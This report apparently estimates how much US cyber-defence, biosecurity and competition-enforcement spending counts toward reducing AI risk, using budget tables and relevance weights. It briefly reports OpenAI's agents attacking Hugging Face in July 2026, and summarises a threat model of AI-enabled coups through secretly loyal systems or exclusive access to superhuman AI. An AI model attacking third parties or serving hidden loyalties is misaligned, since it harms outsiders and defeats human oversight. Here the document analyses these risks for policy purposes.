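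Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could learn from the systems, but argue that defenders gain more because the systems also write repairs. That argument is less convincing because the systems find flaws more reliably than they repair them, and attackers only need to find them. The released systems are difficult to run, which presumably slows attackers as well as defenders, at least attackers without much money.

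Some ordinary cybersecurity budgets are already shifting towards AI. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports that in November 2026 Senate appropriators directed the Treasury to brief Congress on the risk that AI models could exploit unknown flaws at banks. They proposed $59 million for the Treasury's cybersecurity account, the same as the year before. If the Treasury responds by changing how it spends that money, the account could become more relevant to AI without growing.

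### What the large budgets leave undone

Woeste calls open-source software a "drastically underfunded" form of infrastructure but gives no total, and OSTIF has an interest in the claim because it raises money for such work. The contest provides some support for it. The final and semifinal paid $22.5 million to teams that built systems, and the organisers then offered $1.4 million for integrating those systems into real software. Some of ARPA-H's $20 million was also meant for integration, so the actual imbalance is probably smaller.

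Checking findings is one of the jobs that remain. Maintainers already receive many worthless bug reports, and automatic tools can produce more. After the contest, OSTIF hired the security firm Ada Logics to reproduce every finding before anyone contacted a maintainer. This protected maintainers' time, but somebody has to pay for the checking whenever a team runs its system on new projects.

Zhang and colleagues want versions of the systems that run cheaply on one machine, and common interfaces that let a project use several systems together. They also suggest separate contests for low budgets and for open-source language models. Only one finalist used a fine-tuned open model, because commercial models were less risky for teams trying to win.

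As with banks and fraud software, the companies that would benefit have only a weak reason to pay. Every company that uses curl benefits when anyone pays to fix it, so each can wait for another to do so.

Help for organisations outside the federal government is also at risk. At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, objected that the proposed cuts would hit the CISA programmes that warn utilities and states about threats. She cited a threat to water systems that the agency had identified in July and briefed states about. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, replied, "I don't necessarily believe more money means more security", according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. He is right that the amount of spending alone does not determine security, but he did not say which warnings could be cut.

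### A range for the relevance weight

The table applies three sets of guesses about share, carry-over and direction to the $22 billion of US federal spending on cyber defence.

| Guess | Share | Carry-over | Direction | Weight | Money counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5% | $110 million |
| Central | 20% | 25% | 0.7 | 3.5% | $770 million |
| High | 50% | 50% | 1 | 25% | $5.5 billion |

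The share is well below 100% because the budgets cover much routine work, such as documenting compliance, and most of the money protects the government's own networks. CISA, which also helps others, accounts for about a fifth of civilian cyber spending, and the central guess is close to that figure. The high guess is for readers who value protecting federal networks almost as much as protecting hospitals or water systems.

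The high guess for carry-over is roughly the share of planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzer found. The other two guesses are lower because carry-over also compares a dollar of general security with the average dollar spent deliberately on countering AI-enabled attacks, and because models have improved since 2025. The central guess for direction is below one to allow for tools that help attackers, but direction should be close to one for plain repairs and backups.

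A weight between 1% and 10% seems defensible, so the $22 billion counts as between $220 million and $2.2 billion. The low and high rows are less likely, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. Measuring carry-over directly would narrow the range most. An agency could do this by having an AI system attack copies of its networks and recording which existing defences stopped it.

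The range should not be applied uniformly across the budget. The AI Cyber Challenge should get a weight near one, because its teams worked directly on finding and fixing flaws with AI. CISA's warnings to utilities should probably count at more than 10%, and an agency's spending on its own paperwork at close to zero. The range excludes offensive operations. If their weight were −5%, their $5.4 billion would subtract about $270 million, roughly a third of the central estimate.

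These figures apply only to misuse in cyber attacks. Security work should get a lower weight for loss of control, because it can keep an AI system out of some computers but doesn't make the system follow instructions on the computers it is supposed to use.

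## Biosecurity budgets: how much of the money meets the threat AI makes worse

Nobody can test biosecurity the way DARPA tested software defences, because testers cannot release a pathogen to see what stops it. But researchers have counted biosecurity spending for longer than most other safety-relevant spending outside the "AI safety" label, and their totals depend heavily on the rule for what to include. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published its fifteenth annual count of US spending in 2018, and the White House has since produced its own.

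### What counts as biodefence

Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, found $6.69 billion for civilian biodefence in the president's request for fiscal 2014. They included programmes with at least one major element aimed specifically at biodefence. They left out general disaster programmes that did not mention biodefence, money only for pandemic flu, and programmes that protect soldiers but have no civilian use. Even so, 88% of the total was for programmes that also had other goals, such as helping hospitals cope with a rush of patients after any disaster. Only $835 million was for programmes entirely about deliberate biological attacks on civilians.

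Estimates for a single year also change. Franco and Sell found that $574 million of the $5.54 billion requested for fiscal 2013 was solely for biodefence. When Sell and Watson re-estimated that year's budgets, the total was 6% higher and the amount solely for biodefence was 10% lower.

Some jumps in the series come from the timing of payments. Project BioShield buys vaccines and medicines that have little or no commercial market, and in 2009 Congress gave it $2.2 billion to use over five years. The series rises from $5.5 billion in 2008 to $8.2 billion in 2009, then falls to $5.7 billion in 2010. The share solely for biodefence rises from 9% in 2013 to 12% in 2014, but it would have stayed at 9% without the $250 million that the 2014 request added for BioShield.

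Later counts used a wider heading, health security. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, estimated it at $12.9 billion for fiscal 2017. More than half was for general preparedness, about a fifth was for radiological and nuclear threats, and only about 13%, or $1.7 billion, was for biosecurity against bioterrorism. Within months, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (2017) gave a total of $13.71 billion for the same year. The count for fiscal 2019 covered nearly 200 programmes in 12 departments, according to the Center's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018). It included pandemic flu, whereas the 2014 rule had excluded programmes that dealt only with pandemic flu.

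No government office was adding up these sums at the time. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense complained in *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) that each department requested its own biodefence money and negotiated its own budget with the White House. Congress then passed a law requiring a yearly budget crosscut, starting with fiscal 2023. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) puts that year's request at $11.3 billion across 16 departments and agencies.

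Under the White House rule, agencies listed every programme that advanced the goals of the National Biodefense Strategy or could be expected to. If biodefence was only part of a programme's work, officials estimated the percentage of its money to count. That percentage is similar to the share, s, in the relevance weight, although the agencies estimated it for their own programmes, as donors do with the Rio markers. The total leaves out classified programmes, emergency money for COVID-19, and a separate request for $88.2 billion over five years.

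| Fiscal year | Total | What the rule includes | Whose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $574 million | programmes solely for biodefence | Franco and Sell |
| 2013 | $5.54 billion | programmes that have biodefence among their goals | Franco and Sell |
| 2014 | $835 million | programmes solely for biodefence | Sell and Watson |
| 2014 | $6.69 billion | programmes that have biodefence among their goals | Sell and Watson |
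| 2017 | $12.9 billion | all health security, including nuclear and chemical threats | Watson and Watson |
| 2023 | $11.3 billion | whatever part of a programme officials attribute to biodefence | Office of Management and Budget |

For 2013 alone, the wider rule gives almost ten times as much as the narrower one. The 2023 total is higher than the 2014 figure, but the difference may not be growth, because two different organisations produced the figures under different rules. The crosscut won't show whether spending grew either, because the budget office planned to change its definitions in later reports. The first set overlapped and did not match how agencies draw up their budgets.

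The crosscut also divides the money by purpose. Preparedness gets $5.9 billion, response $1.2 billion, surveillance and detection $635 million, and prevention $264 million. Another $2.9 billion is uncategorised. The budget office's summary puts prevention at 6% of the total, but the figures in its table work out to 2.3%, or about 3% excluding the uncategorised money.

### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

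The most detailed current figures come from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the US health department that develops, buys and stores emergency medicines. Congress gave it $3.69 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president has requested $3.34 billion for fiscal 2027. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* lists the main budget lines. The 2026 figures in the table leave out staff costs that ASPR wants to move elsewhere, so the two years are comparable.

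| Budget line | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced research and development of countermeasures | $944 million | $654 million |
| Project BioShield | $850 million | $725 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $938 million | $938 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $308 million | $308 million |
| Health care readiness and recovery | $307 million | $30 million |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | $2 million | $327 million |

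The budget request would cut almost a third of the funding for developing medical countermeasures, the vaccines, drugs, tests and devices that doctors would use in an emergency. It would also eliminate a $10 million item for "Disease X", the usual name for a dangerous pathogen that nobody has yet identified. Though small, that item is probably the one in the request most relevant to an engineered pathogen.

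The last line in the table has the name that best fits this threat, and it would grow enormously from the $10 million it had before ASPR moved the staff costs. The new money is for a reserve of the active ingredients of essential medicines, and for making more drugs, intravenous fluids and medical devices in the United States. ASPR's reason is that more than 95% of the generic drugs Americans take come from two foreign sources. A pandemic could interrupt those supplies, so the reserve has some value in any outbreak, but it would not detect or treat a new disease.

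The request also contains a new management line of $289.8 million, separate from the $327 million. The management line pays for salaries and central costs across most of ASPR's programmes, and only about $8 million of it is for staff of the biodefence line.

Moving the salaries also makes some cuts look larger than they are. ASPR's summary, *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, does not adjust for the move, so it shows the stockpile losing $62 million and countermeasure development losing $396 million. With the adjustment, the stockpile's funding is unchanged and development would lose $290 million.

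A budget request is a weak guide to what agencies will get. For fiscal 2026 the president asked for $2.83 billion for ASPR, and Congress provided about $870 million more. The administration had proposed ending the $240 million programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies, but Congress kept it. The administration is now proposing to end it again.

Four health agencies together had $6.7 billion for countermeasures in fiscal 2025, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). That total excludes the centre that runs the "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line because the centre's work is outside the budget's scope, although ASPR calls that work integral to the effort.

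### Removing the word and removing the work

In February 2026, staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main US funder of infectious disease research, were told to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its web pages. *Nature* obtained the emails, and Scientific American reprinted its report as *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget, or roughly $2.2 billion, pays for projects on emerging diseases and biodefense, including work on chemical and radiation injuries as well as dangerous pathogens.

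The wording change was part of a larger plan. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the institute's parent agency, had described a shift away from the old emphasis on HIV, biodefence and pandemic preparedness. Four employees told *Nature* that they expected the institute to give these subjects lower priority, and that a senior official had ordered a review of the grants. An NIH spokesperson would not discuss specific plans. The administration had already idled the White House office for pandemic preparedness in June 2025, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

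When the instruction went out, the label was being dropped from projects that were still running, so a count by label would have fallen before anyone cancelled a grant. Sell and Watson's rule would be vulnerable to this because it excludes general programmes whose descriptions don't mention biodefence. A count by content would not have changed until the review took effect.

ASPR's figures for countermeasure work at NIH rise from $2.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $3.5 billion in the request for fiscal 2026. But that request predates the instruction to staff, so it is weak evidence of what the review will do.

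The institute was removing the "biodefense" label from work that mostly fitted it, while ASPR wants to put $327 million of mainly ordinary drug supply under "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense," a label that fits it badly. An analyst who searched budgets and websites for "biodefense" would undercount the institute's relevant spending and overcount ASPR's, and the errors would partly cancel in the total.

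### Help for novices and help for experts

AI could increase the threat of biological attacks by guiding people with little training through laboratory work they could not otherwise do, or by helping people who already have skills and money make something more harmful than they could alone.

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested the first possibility in a real laboratory. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. Some had access to AI models, and the others relied on the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of the others.

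Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate to about a fifth of the rate without AI to nearly tripling it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but does little to rule out a moderate one. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are more capable. Its results don't show whether AI helps experts, who don't need help with basic technique.

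The companies worry more about experts in their own assessments. In its June 2026 system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Companies have reasons to play down the dangers of their own products, and perhaps some to play them up, so outside tests would be better evidence.

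The relevance weight depends heavily on which of the two kinds of help matters more. If AI mainly helps novices copy a known pathogen, the existing smallpox vaccine works as well against them as against any other attacker. If it mainly helps experts change a pathogen so that current vaccines and drugs fail, stockpiles of those products may be worth little.

### Defences that do not depend on the pathogen

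Stockpiles are the clearest case of a defence whose value depends on which disease the attacker chooses. The Strategic National Stockpile holds $11.9 billion of supplies, including treatments for anthrax, botulism and smallpox. ASPR estimates a need of $7 billion over the five years to fiscal 2029 for countermeasures to those three diseases and to Ebola and related viruses, about a tenth of its total estimated need of $66.9 billion.

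Another 65% of the estimate is for emerging diseases and for products that work against several threats. The two largest items under these headings are pandemic flu and drugs for resistant bacteria, even though the headings sound close to what an engineered pathogen would require. ASPR chose these items because it ranks respiratory diseases and drug resistance as the highest priorities. The estimates also reflect what agencies would like to have, without regard to competing priorities. The estimated need for countermeasure development alone rises from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027.

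Vaccine platforms are more general, because they are methods of making vaccines that let scientists swap in a component from a new pathogen instead of starting again for each disease. ASPR plans to develop several vaccines this way. Speed is still a limit. For flu, where manufacturers have the most practice, the target is 660 million doses' worth of vaccine material within six months of receiving the virus. An engineered virus that spread quickly could infect much of the world in that time.

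Detection can also be general or specific. An ordinary test finds only the pathogen it was designed to find. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. ASPR is starting a project to bring such tests through regulatory approval. All surveillance and detection made up under 6% of the total in the White House crosscut, and most of that presumably paid for ordinary monitoring.

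Masks and clean air work against airborne pathogens whatever their genetics. The government spent $908 million of emergency money in 2022 and 2023 on factories for masks, gowns and gloves. In 2025 the stockpile closed two warehouses that had held protective equipment, as part of a saving of almost $38 million. Hospital preparation is also useful whatever the pathogen, and the 2027 request would cut it more deeply than any other part.

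The measures aimed most directly at the AI threat barely appear in these budgets. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. That screening matters more if AI can help novices with every other step, since they would still need to obtain the material. AI companies can also train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the models miss. The companies pay for most of this, and neither ASPR's budget nor the White House crosscut includes this private spending.

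### What philanthropists add

A rough 2024 estimate, prepared for Open Philanthropy in at most 40 hours, puts philanthropic spending on biosecurity at about $1 billion a year, with a range of $780 million to $1.6 billion. The four largest sources, which make up almost all of the central estimate, were the Wellcome Trust ($370 million), the Gates Foundation ($330 million), the vaccine coalition CEPI ($180 million) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation ($110 million). CEPI also receives money from governments and from other foundations in the estimate, so some of its money may be counted twice.

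Most of the money went to disease surveillance, vaccine development, research into how pathogens cause disease, and antibiotic resistance. Only about 4%, or $40 million, was aimed at the worst outbreaks, including engineered ones. The author thought donors linked to effective altruism supplied more than 80% of that philanthropic money, and guessed that work explicitly on AI and biology received between $1 million and $10 million a year. DNA screening received a similar amount from philanthropists, although the author suspected DNA companies paid for much more of it themselves.

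These numbers are easy to get wrong. The author first treated the White House's five-year request for $88.2 billion as a yearly budget, and so concluded that the United States paid for 90% of the world's government biosecurity spending. A reader caught the mistake and suggested about 25%. Another reader found that the spreadsheet gave too much weight to funders with several areas of interest. The author expected the totals to be right within a factor of two or three, but was much less sure once the definition of biosecurity was also uncertain.

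The estimate is also out of date. If biosecurity received a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's first $130 million in resilience grants, that alone would come close to the whole $40 million. Some work on AI and biology is also counted in AI safety totals, which the estimate did not draw on. The two sets of figures therefore count some work twice and miss other work.

### Research that can add to the danger

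Part of the biodefence budget pays for knowledge that an attacker could also use. GiveWell noted in an early review of biosecurity that such dual-use research could, in principle, create a pathogen much more harmful than any that has evolved naturally. It did not estimate how likely that was.

The NIH's countermeasure work strongly emphasizes basic research into how pathogens infect people, what makes them virulent and how they resist drugs. Scientists need this knowledge to design treatments, but people who want to cause harm can also read the published results, and AI may make those results easier for them to use. If so, existing research becomes more dangerous as AI models improve.

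The research also has benefits. Nahid Bhadelia, who directs Boston University's Center on Emerging Infectious Diseases, told *Nature* that basic research the institute funded before the pandemic helped scientists develop COVID-19 vaccines in record time. Most infectious disease research probably carries little risk of misuse, with nearly all of the risk in a few projects. No budget identifies those projects, so an analyst has to choose a direction factor for research without knowing how much money goes to them.

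### A range for the biosecurity weight

The $11.3 billion in the White House crosscut is the best base for a relevance weight because it covers the whole government and already leaves out some unrelated work. The figure is a budget request from several years ago, so estimates based on it are only approximate for 2026.

| Guess | Share (s) | Carry-over (c) | Direction (d) | Weight | Money counted |
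|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.25% | $28 million |
| Central | 30% | 10% | 0.7 | 2.1% | $240 million |
| High | 60% | 30% | 1 | 18% | $2 billion |

The low share is roughly the part the Johns Hopkins series found to be solely for biodefence. The central share equals everything under prevention, threat awareness, surveillance and response, plus just under a fifth of preparedness. The high share would include about three quarters of preparedness, on the view that almost anything that helps in a natural pandemic also helps in a deliberate one.

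Carry-over to the AI threat is lower for biosecurity than for cyber defence, partly because many stockpiled products work against only one disease. Direct work on the AI threat, such as DNA screening, might also stop an attack before anyone falls ill. The central direction factor is based on the assumption that 15% of the relevant money does harm.

A weight between 0.5% and 5% seems defensible, and would count about $55 million to $565 million of the $11.3 billion. Someone who thinks AI will mainly help novices should choose a figure near the top, since existing medicines would be more useful in that case. Someone more worried about AI helping experts should choose a lower one, or give extra weight to general measures such as masks and metagenomic sequencing.

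The range applies only to the crosscut total. The $27 billion that 80,000 Hours cites for US biodefence in 2026 is more than twice as large, and the broader definition probably adds work that is less relevant. If the same $240 million were counted out of $27 billion, the weight would be 0.9%. Applying the weight from one total to the other could therefore produce an error of a factor of two or more, even if the biology is right.

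Individual budget lines can differ greatly from the average. DNA screening should have a weight close to one, the reserve of drug ingredients close to zero, and treatments for burns and radiation zero. Research that makes pathogens more dangerous could have a negative weight, possibly a large one. The direction factor assumes that a dollar spent harmfully does no more damage than a dollar spent helpfully does good, which may not hold if one experiment could lead to a pandemic.

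## Competition enforcement: whether it lowers AI risk or trades one risk for another

Nearly all AI work in competition enforcement might do harm, because a case that reduces one AI risk can increase another. In cyber defence and biosecurity, this concern applies to only a small part of the spending.

Competition enforcement is connected to AI safety by the threat of concentrated power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI more capable than humans could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would no longer need human supporters. The people who run AI projects could build systems that are secretly loyal to themselves. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts at weapons development,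 strategy, persuasion and hacking. According to a summary by Forethought, the research organisation behind the paper, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

Competition authorities could help mainly with exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to share their best systems with several stakeholders, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent providers. Governments can only buy from several providers if several exist, and competition authorities are among the few public bodies whose job includes preventing one provider from taking over the market. They can do much less about secret loyalties, and nothing about a general commanding an army of robots.

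Competition agencies are also a weak check on a head of state. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two US agencies that enforce competition law, says it needs its 2027 budget to "effectively pursue President Trump's agenda". An agency that pursues a president's agenda is unlikely to stop that president, whoever it is.

### What the authorities spend

According to the FTC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, Congress gave the agency $383.6 million for fiscal 2026, and the agency requested $426.7 million for 2027. About half goes to competition. The rest pays for consumer protection, which covers fraud and deception and has a separate legal basis.

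The Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the other US enforcer, has $245 million for 2026. Its *FY 2027 Performance Budget Congressional Submission* allots about 60% of the division's money to civil cases and 40% to criminal ones, such as price fixing and bid rigging.

| Authority | Yearly money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | $383.6 million (2026) | about half competition, half consumer protection |
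| DOJ Antitrust Division | $245 million (2026) | civil and criminal competition cases |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | £133.6 million (average of three years to March 2026) | competition, mergers, markets and consumer protection |

The CMA figure is the cost that the authority compares with its estimated benefits to consumers. The European Commission's competition department isn't in the table because most of its costs are salaries paid from the Commission's general budget. It had roughly 900 staff earlier in the decade. If each cost as much as one of the CMA's 1,000 or so employees, the department would cost about £120 million a year, though some of that would pay for policing government subsidies to companies.

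These agencies measure their success in money saved. The FTC estimates that its competition work saved consumers $3.7 billion in fiscal 2025, and Britain's CMA claims almost £25 of benefit for every pound it spends. Neither estimate includes the value of preventing a company from becoming too powerful to control. The FTC says it concentrates on areas that affect affordability, and the CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* (2026) gives the agency's goals as economic growth and household prosperity. An official who chose cases by those standards would pursue a dangerous AI monopoly only if it also raised prices or slowed growth.

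### How much of the money concerns AI

None of the authorities publishes an AI budget, so any estimate has to start from their lists of cases. The competition half of the FTC's money and the civil part of the Antitrust Division's total about $340 million. The FTC budgets 44% of its enforcement money for conduct cases, which challenge how companies behave, and the rest for mergers. If the Antitrust Division divides its civil money the same way, the FTC spends about $84 million on conduct cases and the Division about $64 million.

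The division describes seven civil conduct suits that it has not settled. One of them, against Google's search monopoly, has led to court orders that affect generative AI. If the seven cost the same, that one costs about $9 million a year. A broader count would include every suit against a company that also develops AI. These are three of the division's seven (two against Google and one against Apple) and two of the six that the FTC names (against Amazon and Meta), and together they would cost about $55 million.

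Between 3% and 16% of the $340 million goes to enforcement that concerns AI, depending on what "concerns AI" means. The 3% figure is probably too low, because the Google search case surely costs more than an average suit and the count leaves out AI mergers and investigations that are still secret. The DOJ Antitrust Division says its investigations increasingly involve companies that work on AI and large language models, but it doesn't say how many.

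More money wouldn't necessarily mean more enforcement. Companies pay a fee when they notify the government of a large merger, and the division expects these fees to cover its whole 2027 budget. In fiscal 2025 it collected $49.2 million more than Congress allowed it to spend, which is close to the broad estimate of everything the two agencies spend on AI. Documents from companies under investigation often wait several weeks before the division's lawyers can read them.

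### What the AI cases have achieved

Enforcers began to worry about AI when large technology companies invested in the leading AI developers. In 2024 the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, spoke of an "interconnected web" of partnerships, according to Bloomberg's *Big Tech’s Call for Light Touch on AI Falls Flat With Enforcers* (2024). That year the FTC began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that such deals could make it costly for developers to switch cloud providers and could give the providers sensitive information that their rivals lacked. The FTC's list of enforcement actions for fiscal 2025 includes no competition case against an AI developer.

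The CMA looked at five deals of this kind: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. By March 2025 it had closed all five without blocking or changing any of them. It decided that four did not qualify as mergers it could review. It reviewed and cleared the fifth, Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's team. The links have lasted, and AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, with rights to its intellectual property until 2032.

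Blocking these deals might not have left more independent developers. Training large models takes more money and computing power than a start-up can usually get elsewhere, so without its investors Anthropic might have been a smaller rival to Google or not a rival at all. The partnerships concentrate influence over AI, but they also fund competition.

In September 2025 a federal judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine or its Gemini AI app. The judge also ordered Google to give rivals some of its search data, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Google has appealed, and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division has appealed parts of the remedy it thinks are too weak.

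In December 2025 the European Commission opened one case on Meta's rules that keep rival AI assistants off WhatsApp and another on Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' content for its AI products. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order access for rivals while the investigation continued. In Britain, the CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) records the first three designations under a new law that lets the authority set rules for powerful digital companies. They cover Google's search engine and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. The search designation includes the AI-written answers in Google's results but not the separate Gemini assistant.

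Most of this enforcement work is about distribution, meaning which assistant a person finds on a phone or search page. Distribution has some effect on who will be powerful in ten years, since revenue from customers funds the next generation of models. But Davidson and colleagues worry about who has access to the most capable systems inside a company, which distribution does little to change.

### Why more rivals could be worse

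A rival that receives data under the Google order can build a better product, which shrinks Google's lead. The rival also has more revenue, and both companies have more reason to hurry. If haste leads developers to test less before they train or release a stronger system, the order reduces concentration of power but increases the risk of losing control of AI.

More rivals also make a joint pause harder to keep. If a pause needs every developer to hold back, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, then all of them hold back 73% of the time when there are three developers and 35% of the time when there are ten. In practice their choices wouldn't be independent, because a developer will probably keep the pause if it trusts its rivals and break it if it sees a rival do so. But there is no obvious reason why a larger group would find agreement easier.

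Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg's view that competition gives laboratories a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, because consumers won't buy a dangerous product and a laboratory that sells one will fall behind. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but much less so for harm that falls on someone other than the customer, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

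Competition law can also protect safety directly. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they worked together on exhaust-cleaning technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a Notre Dame law professor and former second in command at the Antitrust Division, told Clubic that AI laboratories that agreed not to deploy safety measures could face similar accusations. Without a ban on such agreements, companies cooperating on safety could agree to do only the minimum.

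### Whether companies may agree to slow down

A company does not break competition law by slowing down on its own, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Legal problems arise when rivals agree to slow down together.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of the most capable models until safety work could catch up. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes this as a request for rival laboratories to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions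 of the idea within hours.

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic example. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a plaintiff could describe a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the laboratories have increased this legal risk by talking about slowing down. Competition economists ask first whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. Bergmayer thinks the companies should have proposed common safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect.

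David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Antitrust Division, disagrees that such agreements reduce output. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the agreements are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets rivals accept a restriction if it is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. The doctrine seems to fit a limit on AI training while companies run an agreed test, but not a limit with no test attached, which looks like the main purpose of the agreement.

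Two recent cases suggest that US enforcers would be sceptical of a public-interest defence. Four truck makers had agreed with a Californian regulator to produce zero-emission engines, even if the underlying rules later turned out to be invalid. In August 2025 the FTC got them to admit that the agreement was unenforceable and to promise not to sign another that lets competitors enforce such terms against one another. An AI pacing agreement that California supervised would closely resemble the truck agreement. The FTC and the Antitrust Division also filed a brief in a lawsuit that accuses three asset managers of pressing coal companies to cut output.

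Some antitrust protection already exists. In a 2014 policy statement, the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies may usually share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for AI, but says it may not settle whether companies may coordinate on pace, capabilities or release dates. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research, but Holland & Knight considers its protection only partial. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials state whether they would challenge a specific plan.

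According to AI Central, the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and they had not been replaced when the article was published. The Trump administration asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, and the comment period closed in May. One think tank proposed not challenging joint research if the participants have less than 25% of the market. That would probably not help the few largest AI developers, whose participation a pause most needs.

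Holland & Knight therefore sees a case for a legislative safe harbour, a rule that protects defined conduct from legal challenge. Agency guidance is weaker because it describes how officials intend to act and, unlike a statutory exemption, does not bind courts or private companies that sue.

Officials and rivals criticized the waiver. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption from competition law. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, saw it as another attempt by incumbents to shape the rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called it a pretext for a cartel.

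Others thought a waiver was unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said competition law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, its current head, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it.

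These people were partly answering different questions. Lehane and Kanter were speaking about safety work in general, which the law mostly allows, but a joint limit on how fast companies train models has not yet been tested in court. The scope of the request has also been unclear. Amodei asked for something narrow, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

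The suspicion has a basis, because a waiver that covered only today's leading developers could let them agree on thresholds that newcomers find hard to meet. That would reduce the danger of a race but increase concentration of power, the opposite of the trade-off in the Google data order. An exemption open to any developer, limited to named tests and supervised by the government would pose less risk of concentrating power, but it would also give companies less of the flexibility they want.

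### An inquiry by a competition agency that is not about competition

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The evidence suggests that the cost belongs under consumer protection rather than competition enforcement, although the FTC does both. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, which are the terms of its consumer-protection powers (*FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts the inquiry with the agency's earlier study of cloud partnerships, which was about competition.

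The inquiry is therefore, at least so far, paid for from the consumer-protection half of the FTC's budget. The FTC has not published what it costs. It also differs from the agency's other consumer work on AI, such as its action against a company that advertised an AI-text detector as 98% accurate when independent testing found 53%. Ferguson began the inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, so the attack can't have been the original reason. But if investigators ask how companies keep their agents under control, the money will go towards addressing loss of control, the one threat that has no obvious outside budget.

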